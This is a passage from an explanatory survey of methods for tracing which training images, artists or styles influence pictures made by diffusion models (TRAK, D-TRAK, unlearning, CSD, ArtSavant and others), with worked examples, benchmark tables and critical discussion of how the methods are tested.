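Here L(xₙ) is the model's error when it estimates the noise in a noisy copy of the training image. Its gradient, ∇L(xₙ), lists how fast the error changes as each parameter changes, so it shows which way training on the image pushes the parameters. The quantity of interest for the generated picture, f(x), is usually the model's error on that picture, and ∇f(x) is its gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the image also tends to lower the error on the picture, and the score is usually positive.

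H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply increase the error on the rest of the data.

Including the Hessian can change which training image scores higher, as an invented model with two parameters shows. Suppose the generated picture's gradient is (2, 1), while training images A and B have gradients (4, 0) and (0, 3). Without the Hessian, A scores 2 × 4 = 8 and B scores 1 × 3 = 3. If the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, dividing by it lowers A's score to 8 / 4 = 2 and leaves B's at 3, so B scores higher. A affects a parameter that many other images also constrain, so giving A slightly more weight in training would change that parameter less. The formula therefore takes some account of redundancy among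 training images.

The Hessian is far too large to compute for a real generator. Even the small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 35.7 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries. The theory also assumes that training has brought the error as low as possible. Li, Le and colleagues point out in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) that large generators rarely meet that condition. Practical methods therefore use approximations, and researchers have to test how well these work.

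### TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

TRAK, a method from 2023, makes the calculation manageable by compressing the gradients. It replaces each list of millions of numbers with a much shorter one (32,768 numbers in the main experiments of Zheng and colleagues). Each new number is a random weighted sum of the old ones, and such sums roughly preserve how well two gradients line up. With φ for a compressed gradient, a simple version of the score is:

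score(xₙ) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ(xₙ)

Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training images, and the matrix in brackets replaces the Hessian. The constant λ keeps the inverse stable. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) adapts TRAK to diffusion models. It computes influence scores for the partly noisy images produced during generation instead of the finished image.

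The linear datamodeling score, proposed alongside TRAK, is a way to grade attribution methods. Researchers draw many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, train new models on each, and measure how well those models handle the generated picture. Then they predict the same results without training, by adding up the attribution scores of the images in each subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, which compares only their order.

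In an invented case, a method gives four training works A, B, C and D scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for a harbour picture. Researchers then train models on four pairs:

| Works in the training data | Predicted: sum of scores | Measured: how well the models handle the picture |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.6 |
| B and D | 3 | 0.7 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.2 |

The two orders agree except that the middle two pairs have swapped places. Each of those pairs is off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8, or 80%. A score of 100% means the orders match exactly, and 0% means they are unrelated.

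Because this test adds scores together, it suits methods whose scores are meant to be summed. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) object in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* that many useful scores are not, including those from resemblance searches and from their own method. Redundancy also causes problems. If artworks A, B and C share a style and any one is enough to teach it, a subset with all three does no better than a subset with one, although its predicted total is three times as high.

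### Better scores without a theory

Zheng and colleagues set out to apply TRAK to diffusion models and found by accident that a less sensible version worked better. TRAK uses the gradient of the model's error, which is the gap between the noise that the model estimates and the noise actually in the picture. Their variant, D-TRAK, uses the gradient of the size of the estimate alone and ignores the actual noise. Training doesn't minimise that quantity, and the test doesn't ask the method to predict it, yet its scores were much higher. These are linear datamodeling scores for generated pictures:

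| Method | CIFAR-10, two categories | CIFAR-10, all ten | ArtBench, two styles | ArtBench, five styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance (CLIP) | 4% | 2% | 9% | 7% |
| TRAK | 16% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| D-TRAK | 26% | 16% | 27% | 24% |

Zheng and colleagues suspect that the error term hides useful information about how each parameter affects the model's estimate. To explore this, they blended the two quantities in different proportions. The theoretically justified choice did worse than every other blend they tried, and they say they have no satisfactory explanation.

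*Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) analyses why TRAK fits diffusion models badly and derives a replacement from their mathematics. In later tests by Li and colleagues, the new method scored 30% on two ArtBench styles, compared with 23% for D-TRAK, but the two were about equal on a set of Pokémon pictures. Theory can therefore help, but D-TRAK's success shows that a derivation is not enough reason to trust a method. Even the best of these results are weak correlations. A score of 30% means the method predicts the order of the retrained models better than chance, but with many mistakes.

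### Unlearning the generated picture

A different family of methods uses unlearning, which means adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on something. The obvious use would be to unlearn each training image in turn and see whether the generated picture suffers, but that takes one run per training image. Wang and colleagues reverse the roles. They unlearn the generated picture, as if it had been in the training data, and then check which real training images the model handles worse:

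θ′ = θ₀ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(x)

score(xₙ) = L(xₙ; θ′) − L(xₙ; θ₀)

θ₀ stands for the original parameters and θ′ for the new ones, N is the number of training images, and α sets the size of the step. The first line moves the parameters in the direction that increases the error on the generated picture. F, the Fisher information, estimates how much the training data depends on each parameter, and its inverse keeps the important ones from moving far. The second line is the increase in error on a training image. A large increase suggests that the image and the picture rely on the same information in the model.

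When Wang and colleagues left out the protection from F, the method ranked images no better than chance. They also got better results by changing only the parts of the network that connect the words of the prompt to the picture.

They graded the method by removal. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the top-ranked 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images from a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs and trained a new model from scratch. That comes to 330 new models for every method in the comparison. The table gives the average increase in error on the generated picture, in thousandths:

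| How they chose the images | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Resemblance (DINO) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

The gap between unlearning and D-TRAK is within the margin of error, and D-TRAK changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures more. More surprisingly, DINO, a general-purpose network for comparing images that was not trained for attribution, beat TRAK when 4,000 images were removed. In this collection of everyday photographs, the images that looked most like an output were often among those that influenced it, though resemblance and influence don't always coincide.

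### A test with a known source

Both of these tests require too much retraining to use on a full-size generator. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, avoided this problem by adding a source instead of removing one. They trained Stable Diffusion a little further on an exemplar, which was either one photograph of an object or a small set of pictures in one style (about seven on average). The exemplar must have influenced the customised model's pictures, so the researchers know at least one source that influenced each picture. They made more than 18,000 such models and over four million pictures.

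An attribution method then has to find the exemplar among a million other images from LAION. The 2023 paper tested only searches by resemblance, using six networks. On average, the top ten results included 19% to 55% of the exemplars for objects, but only 17% to 23% for styles. Ten random picks would find about 0.001%. ALADIN, a network designed to describe style, did worse on styles than three general-purpose networks.

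In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested their unlearning method on 20 of the customised models. It matched the best resemblance searches on objects and did clearly better on artists' styles. They explain that a resemblance search can confuse images that share an output's subject with images that share its style. For a picture of a lighthouse in the harbour painter's style, the search may return photographs of lighthouses.

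The benchmark's weakness is that customisation gives the exemplar far more weight than it would have in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues checked in 2023 whether networks that did well on the benchmark also did well when the added set was larger and its images were unrelated. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.89 for sets of up to 100 images, but fell to 0.10 for sets of 1,000. A good result on the benchmark is therefore useful evidence about adapters trained on a few paintings, like those of Ren and colleagues, but weak evidence about which of a billion images shaped an ordinary output.

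### Faster and more specific scores

Newer methods have overtaken most of these scores from 2023 and 2024, and some recent work looks at how much time, storage and money attribution takes. With a training set of about 100,000 images, the unlearning method needs 2.3 hours to attribute one picture that took 21.5 seconds to make. D-TRAK needs 47 seconds, but it must store 30 gigabytes of gradients, which is more than the training images take up. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* that image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, so running a slow method would cost much more than the sale brings in.

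They therefore used the slow method to train a fast one. They generated 5,000 pictures and, for each, used an improved version of unlearning to rank 10,000 similar training images by influence. They then trained a small network to turn an image and its caption into a list of numbers, so that images with more influence on a picture get numbers closer to the picture's own. Attribution then requires only a search for the closest numbers, which takes about 19 milliseconds.

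In the removal test with 500 photographs, the fast method increased the error by 0.0053, compared with 0.0058 for the slow method it learned from and 0.0049 for the same search without the extra training. The fast method therefore keeps part of the slow method's advantage over a search based on resemblance alone.

Wang and colleagues also applied the fast method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a collection of 400 million images. Retraining was impractical at that scale, so they could check only whether the fast method reproduced the slow method's rankings. It reproduced them well only when it could use captions, which suggests that the slow method's scores closely follow the text. If so, a postcard of the harbour painter's work with an unhelpful caption might get a low score however much it had contributed. The fast method also learns only the order of the images, so it could produce the same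 list whether a picture owes most of its look to ten works or a tiny amount to each of ten million.

Outsiders can't calculate gradients for a closed model. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes comparing patches of the output with patches of the training images, which requires access to the images but not the model.

To make gradient methods more specific, Li and colleagues learned a weight for each group of a network's parameters. They had observed that some parts of a network carry much more information about influence than others, and that subject, style and background depend on different parts. Nobody knows the true influences, so they started from the existing method's own ranking and adjusted the weights to make its top images stand out more from the rest. The weights raised the linear datamodeling score of every method they tried on diffusion models.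 On two ArtBench styles, for example, D-TRAK's score rose from 23% to 25%.

They then learned separate weights for style, subject and background. To test these, they trained Stable Diffusion further on 600 images, with 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. Each new picture combined one of each, so 20 training images counted as correct for its style, 20 for its subject and 20 for its background. The table gives the share of the top ten images that were correct for each element, using subjects, styles and backgrounds that had played no part in learning the weights:

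| Method | Style | Subject | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance search | 13% | 13% | 16% |
| D-TRAK | 62% | 19% | 18% |
| D-TRAK with weights for that element | 73% | 51% | 27% |

This is good evidence that influence on style can be estimated separately from influence on subject matter, which a single score for the whole image doesn't allow. The test is easier than real attribution, though, because each style came from a small, clearly labelled set. Stable Diffusion had also probably learned some of the styles, such as watercolour illustration, before the extra training, so part of their true source may lie outside the 600 images, where the test can't credit it.

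### Mirrored unlearning

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, revised the idea of unlearning the generated picture. They copy the model and keep training the copy on its original data, while also increasing its error on the picture. They stop when that error is close to that of a network with no training, so the process destroys what the copy can do with the picture without wrecking the rest. For each training image and each sample of noise, they then compare the copy's error L₂ with the original model's error L₁:

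score = average of (L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁)

Dividing by the sum stops images with unusually large errors from dominating the ranking. Both models also get exactly the same noise, because a model's error on an image varies a lot with the noise. This was the most important part of the design, and performance fell by 19% on average when the researchers used different noise for each measurement.

For their removal test, they generated 20 pictures, removed the top 2% of training images for each (up to 40% of the collection in total) and retrained. They regenerated the pictures from the same seeds and did the same after random removals. The grade is the chance that a picture changed more after the targeted removal than after the random one, so 0.5 means that the method is no better than random choice. They ran the test six times and averaged over four measures of similarity:

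| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance (CLIP) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Unlearning (2024) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| D-TRAK | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Mirrored unlearning (2026) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The revised method is ahead on all three collections, by a wide margin on the first two. The 2024 unlearning method performs close to chance, although it came first in its developers' removal test. Serrà and colleagues suggest that this is partly because of its design and that its settings are hard to tune. They tuned those settings only on CIFAR-10, and their generators had a different structure from the one in the 2024 test. A method's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

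Serrà and colleagues also found that almost no two methods shared more than 35% of their top-ranked images. Two methods could therefore both beat random choice and still trace the same picture to mostly different works. The researchers' own methods tend to perform best in these comparisons, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Influence in language models

The same mathematics applies to text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled influence functions up to language models with billions of parameters, using an approximation called EK-FAC that breaks the Hessian into much smaller matrices. They found that the most influential passages tended to share words with the output in smaller models, but were more often related to it by theme in larger ones.

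The more accurate the estimates are, the more that pattern can be trusted. Li and colleagues tested EK-FAC on GPT-2-small, an early language model, trained on 232,585 passages from Wikipedia. EK-FAC had the best linear datamodeling score of the four methods compared, at 15%, or 18% with learned weights.

A second test ranked the methods in a different order. For each piece of test text, the finished model was trained for one more step on the 128 passages that a method ranked highest, and the score measured how much more probable the text became. TRAK scored highest, at 7.8%, compared with 5.5% for EK-FAC and 0.4% for random passages. TRAK was therefore better at finding passages that help when the model sees them again, although EK-FAC was better at predicting the effect of leaving data out.

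Both results show that the rankings contain real information, but the low datamodeling scores show that they leave out a lot. The experiment used one small model, so it tests the estimates but not whether influence becomes more abstract as models grow.

### Scoring whole styles

The methods so far score individual images, but a dispute over style usually concerns a body of work. Adding up the scores of its images is unreliable because the images can substitute for one another. *Guda* instead estimates what would happen if a whole group were missing. It starts from the full model, unlearns one group at a time, and compares how well the two models account for the generated picture:

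influence of group k = ELBO(x; full model) − ELBO(x; model without k)

The ELBO is a standard lower estimate of how probable a model makes a picture, on a logarithmic scale. A large positive difference suggests that the group influenced the picture.

To make the model unlearn a style, the researchers take that style's training pictures and replace the words in each caption that describe the style with words for another style, keeping the subject the same. They then train the model to respond to the original caption as the full model responds to the altered one. A second part of the training keeps the model's behaviour on the remaining styles the same. They do this only once per style and can then use the resulting models for any number of pictures.

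They first tested this on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 by retraining ten models from scratch, each without one category. For 2,048 generated pictures, they checked whether the most influential category according to each method matched the one found by retraining. Their method matched in 73% of cases, the Diffusion Attribution Score in 72%, and a resemblance search in 66%. Their method took about 2 hours in total, compared with 35 for the Diffusion Attribution Score and 208 for retraining.

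The test on artistic styles is more relevant and much harder. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on 60 styles and scored 16 of them, using prompts that described a style without naming it. Over 320 pictures, their method and retraining ranked the same style first 46% of the time. A resemblance search matched retraining's top style 34% of the time, and the 2024 unlearning method did so 5% of the time, slightly below the 6% expected from guessing.

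The method is the best of the three at this task, but it still gets the main style wrong more than half the time. The retrained models also began as copies of Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a great deal of art from the web. Leaving a style out of the later training removes 1 of 60 sets of pictures and leaves in place whatever the model had already learned about that style.

### What removing many images says about one

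Dai and Gifford found that one can often leave out any single work or artist without affecting a generated picture. Most of the tests above change many images at once, so they are weak evidence about whether any single work matters:

| Test | What changes in the training data |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | The top 1,000 images go, at least a tenth of the smaller collections |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | The top 500 to 4,000 images go, or 0.4% to 3.4% |
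| Serrà and colleagues | The top 2% go for each of 20 pictures, up to 40% in total |
| *Guda* | A whole category or style goes |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | One image or a small set comes in |

The linear datamodeling score belongs with the first four, since every subset leaves out many images at once.

As the 2024 removal test shows, such a result reveals little about any one image. Removing 500, 1,000 or 4,000 photographs at random raised the error by 3.5 thousandths each time, so almost all of that increase probably comes from retraining. Removing the 500 that the unlearning method ranked highest raised it by 5.6 thousandths. The extra 2.1 thousandths averages 0.0042 thousandths per image, less than 1/800 of the increase from random removal. One photograph might account for much more than the average, but the test could not identify which one.

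Defenders of these methods can reply that the methods were never presented as a way to find a single source. Wang and colleagues define influence for a collection of images. They call a collection influential if a model retrained without it can no longer produce the picture. Under that definition, removing 500 images together is the right test.

The random removals also support the methods. Serrà and colleagues found that models retrained without a random 40% of their data still produced strikingly similar pictures from the same seeds. Targeted removals of up to the same size changed the pictures much more. The number of missing images can't explain that difference, so the rankings must identify images that matter, at least in combination. The test shows less precisely which images affect which picture, because the works removed for one picture may also affect the other 19.

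The customisation benchmark shows that these methods can find a single source image when that image has been given an unusually large role. Dai and Gifford's claim is about ordinary training on large collections, where no image has such a role, so the two findings are compatible.

The limits of these tests matter most if people use the scores to judge one artist's influence. Each method scores every training image separately, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can miss interactions within groups of images. Suppose 30 of the harbour painter's canvases are among the 1,000 highest-scoring images for a generated picture, and removing all 1,000 changes the picture. The change could be due to her 30 canvases, the other 970 images, or the combination. Removing only her paintings would help to distinguish these possibilities.

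## Scoring resemblance with software and human judges

Most artists cannot retrain a generator or inspect its training data, but they can compare a generated picture with their own work. Researchers have built software that scores the resemblance, and some have asked artists and art historians to judge it by eye.

### Training a network to recognise style

Ordinary image-comparison networks tend to judge style poorly because they often learn to ignore colour and texture, which are a large part of it. A common training method makes two altered copies of a picture, often by shifting the colours, blurring the picture or turning it grey. The network learns to give the copies similar lists of numbers despite these changes, and to give other pictures different ones.

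Somepalli and colleagues kept this method but changed the alterations. Their copies differ only in size, rotation and flipping, which leave colour and brushwork alone. They also used the tags for artists, movements and media that they had found in LAION captions. When pictures i and j share a tag, the training brings their numbers closer together by reducing this error:

error = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ) ]

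Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between pictures i and j, k runs over the other pictures in the same batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The error falls as i becomes more similar to j than to the rest. They added 0.2 times the error from the altered copies and started from CLIP instead of an untrained network. They call the resulting style descriptor Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD).

To find the training images closest in style to a generated picture, one computes the descriptor for every image in the collection and for the picture, then lists the images with the most similar numbers. Somepalli and colleagues tested this kind of search on 80,096 WikiArt images by 1,119 artists. They used a fifth of the images as queries and counted a match as correct if the same artist had made both works:

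| Method | Closest match is by the same artist | At least one of the ten closest is |
|---|---|---|
| Texture statistics (VGG) | 25.9% | 52.7% |
| DINO | 46.9% | 71.0% |
| CLIP | 59.4% | 82.9% |
| CSD | 64.6% | 85.7% |

A random guess would be correct about 0.09% of the time, so all four methods detect something that distinguishes artists. CSD is the most accurate, but only about five percentage points better than the CLIP network it started from. When it got the artist wrong, it usually still got the movement right. For example, it confused Claude Monet with Alfred Sisley and Gustave Loiseau, who also painted Impressionist landscapes, and Pablo Picasso with his fellow Cubist Georges Braque.

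Somepalli and colleagues also showed a work of art to 30 people with no training in the task and asked which of four others was by the same artist. The people did worse than every network tested except one designed to detect copies. This shows that the task is hard for untrained people, but it doesn't show that software would beat an art historian or a painter's regular buyers.

### What the descriptor found in Stable Diffusion

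For each of the 96 artists in their Stable Diffusion test, Somepalli and colleagues averaged the descriptors of the artist's paintings and compared generated pictures with that average. After looking through the pictures, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. They described these limits as a hypothesis, and a score of 0.8 shouldn't be read as an 80% probability.

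Greg Rutkowski's style was recognisable in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in those from version 2.1. Because his work had reportedly been left out of the later version's training data, the researchers suspected that work by five other artists with low scores, including Ruan Jia and Wadim Kashin, had been left out too. That is a reasonable guess, but a low score can't confirm it, because the score would also fall if the later version's text encoder no longer connected a name with the right pictures, even if all the pictures were still in the training data.

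A high score can also result from memorisation. When prompted for a painting in the style of Warhol, version 2.1 always produced a version of his *Marilyn Diptych*, and when prompted with Klimt's name, it always produced *The Kiss*. Such pictures would score high for style, but they are closer to memorised works than to a style applied to a new subject.

Some styles also transfer to new subjects better than others. Among artists whose style the model imitated well, those who had painted a wider variety of subjects tended to lose less of their style score when the prompt asked for a dog (correlation 0.57). If this pattern holds generally, a painter who painted only harbours may be much harder to imitate in a portrait than in a harbour scene.

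Searching for sources was much less accurate for generated pictures than for real paintings. When prompts gave only an artist's name, the closest match among the tagged LAION images was tagged with that name 24.5% of the time. When the prompt also asked for a woman, a house or a dog, this fell to 10.8%, 6.4% and 4.9%. The generated pictures may have contained less of the artist's style, or the descriptor may have relied partly on the artist's usual subjects. These figures aren't enough to tell which. They are probably too low, because many LAION captions don't name the artist, so some correct matches counted as errors.

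### Separating style from subject

CLIP is the clearest example of how subject matter can mislead a search for style. When Somepalli and colleagues generated a dog in the style of Van Gogh, CLIP's closest match was another picture of a dog. For a mother and baby in the style of Amedeo Modigliani, it was another mother and baby. CSD found works by the right artists, even though they showed different subjects.

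*StyleDecoupler* tries to subtract the subject directly. CLIP responds to both subject and style, whereas DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, responds mainly to subject. The method gives each picture two lists of numbers. The first, r, combines CLIP's numbers for the picture with its numbers for a description of the style, written by the language model GPT-4o. The second, c, combines DINOv2's numbers, converted to match CLIP's, with CLIP's numbers for a description of the subject. With both lists scaled to length 1, the style is:

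style = r − α (r · c) c, where α = 1 − r · c

(α is never allowed to fall below zero, and the result is scaled back to length 1.)

Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and c is (1, 0). Their overlap, r · c, is 0.6, so α is 0.4 and the formula subtracts 0.24 from the first number of r. After rescaling, the style is about (0.41, 0.91), and its overlap with the subject has fallen from 0.6 to 0.41. The method leaves some overlap by design, since style and subject can be connected. But when the two lists are nearly identical, α is close to zero and almost nothing is removed. So if the software describes a picture almost entirely by its subject, most of that subject remains in the style score.

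The table shows how often the closest match was by the same artist, on WikiArt and on the collection that *StyleDecoupler* introduced, WeART:

| Method | WikiArt | WeART | Chinese art in WeART | Children's illustration in WeART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.4% | 66.8% | 52.5% | 59.4% |
| CSD | 63.1% | 60.2% | 37.8% | 44.4% |
| StyleDecoupler | 63.6% | 70.3% | 63.9% | 67.6% |

On WeART, CSD did worse than plain CLIP, especially on Chinese art. CSD's extra training seems to have made it better at the kinds of art common in its tagged images and worse at others. Its scores could therefore be misleading for artists from traditions that those tags barely cover.

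Subtracting the subject accounts for only part of *StyleDecoupler*'s advantage over CLIP. On WikiArt, adding the written descriptions raised CLIP's result from 58.4% to 62.1%, and adding the numbers from DINOv2 raised it another 1.5 points. On WeART, the two steps helped about equally. GPT-4o may also recognise some famous paintings, so its descriptions could hint at who painted them.

### Recognising an artist across a body of work

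Moayeri and colleagues argue that comparing pictures one pair at a time is the wrong way to detect a copied style. They prompted Stable Diffusion 2 with the titles of 1,500 Van Gogh works. Very few outputs closely resembled the named work, but his style appeared consistently. They therefore ask whether software can distinguish an artist's works from those of many others, and whether it assigns generated pictures to the same artist.

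The tool ArtSavant compares an artist with 372 others who each have at least 100 works on WikiArt, about 91,000 works in total. It uses one method for the overall look of the work and another for its individual elements. This division is modelled on how US courts compare artworks.

The first method, DeepMatch, is a small classifier that takes CLIP's numbers for a picture and chooses one of the 372 artists. Moayeri and colleagues trained it on 80% of the works and tested it on the rest, where it named the right artist for 72.8% of pictures. They counted an artist as recognisable if DeepMatch got at least half of that artist's test pictures right, and 89.3% of the artists met this threshold. Most of the others only just missed it, often because they painted much like someone else. Jamie Wyeth, for example, paints very much like his father, Andrew.

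The second method, TagMatch, is less accurate but easier to explain to an artist or a judge. It uses CLIP to label each work with terms from a list of 260, such as "impressionism", "pale blue colors" and "smooth texture", then looks for combinations of terms that occur together in at least three of an artist's works. Long combinations can be unique to one artist, even though each term in them may apply to hundreds. To identify who made a set of pictures, TagMatch finds the artist who shares the set's rarest combinations. It ranked the right artist first 61.6% of the time and in its top five 82.5% of the time.

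The labels are open to dispute. Moayeri and colleagues asked three people to check a label on each of 1,000 artworks. At least two of the three rejected the label in 17% of cases, and all three gave the same answer in only 51%. The labels also include "boats", "port" and "clouds", so a combination that seems to describe the harbour painter's style might mostly describe what she paints.

Researchers tested for copying by prompting Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney with the titles of artworks followed by the artists' names. Averaged over the three models, DeepMatch attributed at least half of the generated pictures to the named artist for 20.2% of the artists. For sixteen artists, the average share of pictures attributed to them was above 75%. These included Van Gogh and Monet, but also Jacek Yerka, a living and less famous painter.

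The sample report for Canaletto shows how an artist would see the results. DeepMatch attributed to him 88.37% of his own works and 70.34% of the pictures generated with his name. The report also lists a combination of terms that is unique to his work among the artists in the collection and reappears in the generated pictures. This is good evidence that a model can produce recognisable Canalettos on request. But the prompts included the titles of his paintings, which often name places in Venice, his best-known subject, so the classifier may partly have recognised the city rather than his style.

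When Moayeri and colleagues replaced the titles with prompts such as "A bottle in forest in the style of Jeff Koons", the share of artists at risk fell from 20% to 8%. Classifiers built on DINOv2 also matched fewer artists than those built on CLIP, although both ranked the artists in a similar order. The 20% is therefore best read as a result for one kind of prompt and one classifier. It may also underestimate the risk from a determined imitator, because Moayeri and colleagues did not test models trained further on one artist's work.

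DeepMatch has to assign every picture to someone in its collection. If the collection included the harbour painter but not the other painters of her coast, DeepMatch might assign their work to her too. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps can make a style seem more distinctive than it is. To test this more strictly, they removed the most similar real artist from the collection, retrained the classifier, and checked whether it would flag that artist's work as copying the original artist. In the comparison with OpenJourney's pictures, it did so in only three cases, and the generated pictures it flagged always matched the original artist more strongly than the removed artist's work did. The generators were therefore imitating some artists more closely than any other artist in the collection did.

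### Guessing which artist the prompt named

A generated picture can contain clues to which artist its prompt named without looking much like that artist's work. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, tested whether software could identify the named artist from the picture alone. They collected 1.95 million pictures from four generators, covering 110 artists. Some prompts were short, such as "a picture of the ocean in the style of" an artist. Others were longer ones that Midjourney users had written, with a different artist's name inserted.

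No method exceeded 91% accuracy in any single-artist test. CSD did relatively well on short prompts and on artists that the trained classifiers had not seen, while classifiers trained on generated pictures did better on long prompts and familiar artists. Su and colleagues conclude that working out from a generated picture which artist the prompt named is a different problem from recognising the artist's real work. A generator may respond to a name in its own consistent way, which a classifier can learn even if the artist would not recognise the result.

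Long prompts also weaken the effect of an artist's name. Su and colleagues generated pictures with and without the name, keeping the rest of the prompt and the seed the same. With SDXL, the average CLIP similarity between the two versions was 0.57 for short prompts and 0.74 for long ones, where higher similarity means the name changed the picture less. This result supports Somepalli and colleagues' report that visible copying usually occurred only with shorter prompts, though they also concluded, inconsistently, that complex prompts increase style copying.

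A related test measured how well software could detect from an image whether its prompt had named any artist. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier using CSD was right 92.5% of the time for short prompts and 70.2% for long ones, so a platform that bans prompts that name artists would make many mistakes if it relied on the image alone.

Su and colleagues left two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, out of the benchmark because including an artist's name in the prompt often had little or no effect on the images. They suggest the developers may have filtered the training data, but note that the models might still produce a style if the prompt describes it. A low score on a test that uses only names is therefore weak evidence that a newer model cannot imitate an artist.

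### Artists grade imitations of their own work

Artists know their own work better than any other judge, but they also have a stake in the answer. For *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked twelve contemporary artists for three works each and had ChatGPT make two pastiches of every work. They prompted it for a new picture in the artist's spirit, technique and style, with a different composition and concept. The artists graded the pastiches from 1 to 10 on artistic value and on how far they recognised their own artistic language.

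For the follow-up, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Back with a Copy*, gave the same works and prompt to a newer image model from Google's Gemini family. In both studies, they also used five networks to measure the distance between each original and its pastiches, where a smaller number means a closer match:

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Artists: recognise own style (1–10) | 3.58 | 4.99 |
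| Artists: artistic value (1–10) | 4.83 | 4.26 |
| Distance in colour and texture (AdaIN) | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Distance in subject and concept (CLIP) | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| Distance in artistic style (ResNet-50) | 0.454 | 0.441 |
| Distance in fine visual detail (DINOv2) | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| Distance in perceptual features (VGG19) | 0.674 | 0.699 |

The artists recognised more of themselves in Gemini's pictures but thought them slightly less valuable as art. Artists therefore don't necessarily think a closer imitation of their work is a better picture. Individual grades varied widely, and most of the artists belong to the same gallery, so the averages may not hold for other artists.

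Dinu and colleagues conclude that the models match texture and colour well but largely fail to reproduce composition. The distances are weak evidence for this. Each network has its own scale, so a distance of 0.063 on one and 0.674 on another doesn't show that texture is ten times closer than composition. It would help to know how far apart two unrelated works are on each scale. The prompt also asked for a different composition, so a large difference there could mean that the model followed its instructions.

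They also found that the artists' average grade for ChatGPT, converted to a distance of 0.642, was close to VGG19's 0.648 for the first pastiche of each work. They took this to suggest that perceptual features matter when people judge style. But two averages can agree by coincidence, even if the grades and distances differ for every picture. The conversion also divides the grade by 10, although the scale starts at 1, and correcting for this gives about 0.71. The follow-up is a better check, and there the artists saw more of their style in Gemini's pictures, while the VGG19 distances from the originals increased.

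The artists' comments suggest what the software misses. Ion Grigorescu had deliberately left his painting *Măriuca* visually incomplete, and ChatGPT filled in the rest of the scene. Tom Chamberlain, who builds up his drawings by repeatedly erasing and redrawing marks, said the pastiches "make me want more hand, more touch". A network trained to match images from the web may give little weight to unfinished areas or traces of erasure.

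Higher grades may also reflect copying rather than better imitation of style. The artist Philip Patkowitsch said Gemini's versions presented his work better, but only because they used parts of the original image. If other artists responded to copied parts the same way, copying from the uploaded pictures explains some of the rise from 3.58 to 4.99.

### Experts disagree about historical styles

Art historians have less personal stake in the result, but they may disagree with one another. Deliège, Marlot and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game?*, asked three experts to compare pictures from Midjourney v6 with five movements and ten painters, including Monet, Picasso and Hilma af Klint. The team generated 300 pictures, 20 for each movement or painter.

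The experts used nine scales from 0 to 100, such as sharp to blurred, symmetrical to asymmetrical, and saturated to desaturated. Instead of giving each picture a number, they marked the range that covers about 95% of the real works, and then did the same for the generated ones. This gave 810 ranges in all. Treating each range as a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, Deliège and colleagues calculated:

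shift = (m_generated − m_real) / s_real

spread = s_generated / s_real

If an expert places Monet's real works between 30 and 50 on one scale and the generated ones between 36 and 44, the shift is zero and the spread is 0.4. The generated pictures are typical of Monet but less varied, which the study classes as a stereotype. If the generated pictures lie between 55 and 75, the shift is about 4.9, which counts as a bad match. Smaller differences count as fair or excellent matches.

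The table shows how each expert's 135 comparisons came out, leaving out percentages that the study does not give:

| | Excellent | Fair | Stereotype | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 26% | 35% | 33% | – |
| Expert 2 | 21% | 61% | – | – |
| Expert 3 | – | – | 32% | 59% |

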